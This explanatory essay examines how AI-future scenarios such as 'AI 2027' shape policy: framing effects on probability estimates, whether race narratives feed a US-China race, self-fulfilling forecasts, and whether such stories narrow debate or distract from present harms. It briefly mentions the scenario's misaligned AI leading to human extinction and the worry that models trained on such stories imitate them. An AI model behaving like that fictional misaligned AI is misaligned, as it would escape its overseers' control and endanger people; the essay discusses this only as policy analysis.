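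People's estimates also depend on how the question is phrased. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second group the higher number, which is impossible because everyone in the second group is also in the first. When asked how many out of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent made this mistake. An official can imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which a foreign government steals a leading model, and then count how many of those also contain a treaty.

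A list of outcomes based on a set of scenarios should include one for futures that none of the scenarios describe. Otherwise, the described futures will get all the probability just because they are on the list. In the example above, a future left out of the scenarios might be one where AI does most of the office work in large firms and hardly any in small ones.

A department could also give half its staff the full scenario and the other half only a list of the main events. If those who read the full scenario think the events are much more likely than the others do, the department should ask whether the extra pages contained evidence or only made the events easier to picture. The test is easy to run, and the staff who got the list can read the full scenario afterwards.

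Writers can put a probability next to each major event and state which details they chose only because the story needed something specific. Many readers will ignore these notes, but they are useful to an official deciding which parts of the story should affect a budget.

### Do stories about a race encourage one?

Some critics worry that a story about America racing China for superintelligence helps cause that race. Suppose American officials read that China is two months behind and drop a safety rule to stay ahead. Chinese officials drop one of their own in response. Both governments then have more reason to race than they did before anyone read the story.

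Forecasts sometimes help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how the number of components on a chip grew. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can similarly attract money and talent that make it arrive sooner. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks, so they may repeat the same mistake to one another.

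The AI race between the United States and China predates *AI 2027*. American officials began restricting chip exports to China in 2022, and Fortune (2025) described an AI arms race between the two countries in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. The scenario's more pessimistic ending also presents the race as a disaster that leads to human extinction.

The extinction in AI 2027 may not be the part readers remember. An official who thinks alignment will be easy can dismiss it and still worry about the theft of Agent-2, one of the story's AI models. The story also predicts that America will stay ahead of China. American officials who believed this might be more willing to race, since they would expect to win. Readers including Max Harms doubted that China would be as far behind as it is in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended the prediction, mainly because they thought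 even a small lead would grow quickly during an intelligence explosion.

The strong version of the criticism therefore fails, but the story may still have encouraged some officials to race. Writers can reduce this risk by describing cooperation in as much detail as competition, so that officials who fear China can consider an alternative to racing. *AI 2040* does this at length, although critics found the cooperation much less believable than the race.

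A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuaded companies to improve their security and China then failed to steal a model, its prediction of a theft would be wrong partly because the warning had worked. This makes the scenario harder to evaluate. A wrong prediction doesn't prove that the warning was useless, though the scenario shouldn't get credit for every disaster that doesn't happen.

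Another worry is that AI systems trained on stories about misaligned AI will learn to behave like the AI in the stories. The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

### Do they narrow the debate?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that influential accounts of AI's future make that future seem inevitable and leave governments with too few options. They analysed one text from each of three groups: a statement by MIRI on existential risk, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present injustice.

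Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each of the three texts predicts a particular future unless people adopt its proposed remedy. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets with little regulation, and DAIR wants affected communities to have more power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this structure turns the debate into a choice between extremes. They would prefer governments to monitor what AI systems actually do and adjust the rules as they learn more.

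They did not study *AI 2027*, but some of the criticism applies to it. The story's outcome depends on one committee vote between racing and pausing. A reader could easily forget that governments might also subsidise safer methods, limit AI in weapons or make companies insure against accidents. *AI 2027* did invite people to write alternative scenarios and publicised Yitzi's, but few of its readers will look for these less famous versions.

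The charge of inevitability is weaker. MIRI predicts disaster if companies keep building more capable AI, but it recommends a halt because it thinks people can still prevent the disaster. It is still fair to ask whether a halt is the only way to prevent it, and a story with two endings is a poor way to answer that question.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also see signs of this way of thinking in existing policy. For example, a 2023 American executive order used the amount of compute in a training run as a threshold for regulation, which treats compute as a measure of danger. But officials may have chosen compute because it is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't show how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

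Many critics fear that talk of superintelligence will distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

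The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that people can worry about both, at least shortly after reading headlines. A long story that takes an evening to read could have a different effect.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments provide less evidence about institutions. A legislator may worry equally about biased hiring software and misaligned superintelligence, but a committee with time for ten hearings can't hold ten on each. Funding and expert staff are also limited.

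*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Critics have to show, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that this takes attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and could also explain why more people began to worry about existential risk. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract governments from present harms by opposing regulation and promising to regulate themselves, but critics would still need to show that talk of existential risk gave those executives their influence.

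Researchers could look for displacement in budgets and hearing schedules. The critics would have a clear example if a regulator read a scenario and moved ten investigators from discrimination cases to superintelligence, but not if it hired ten new people for that work. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe Britain's AI Security Institute as studying both loss of control over advanced AI and problems such as bias and misuse.
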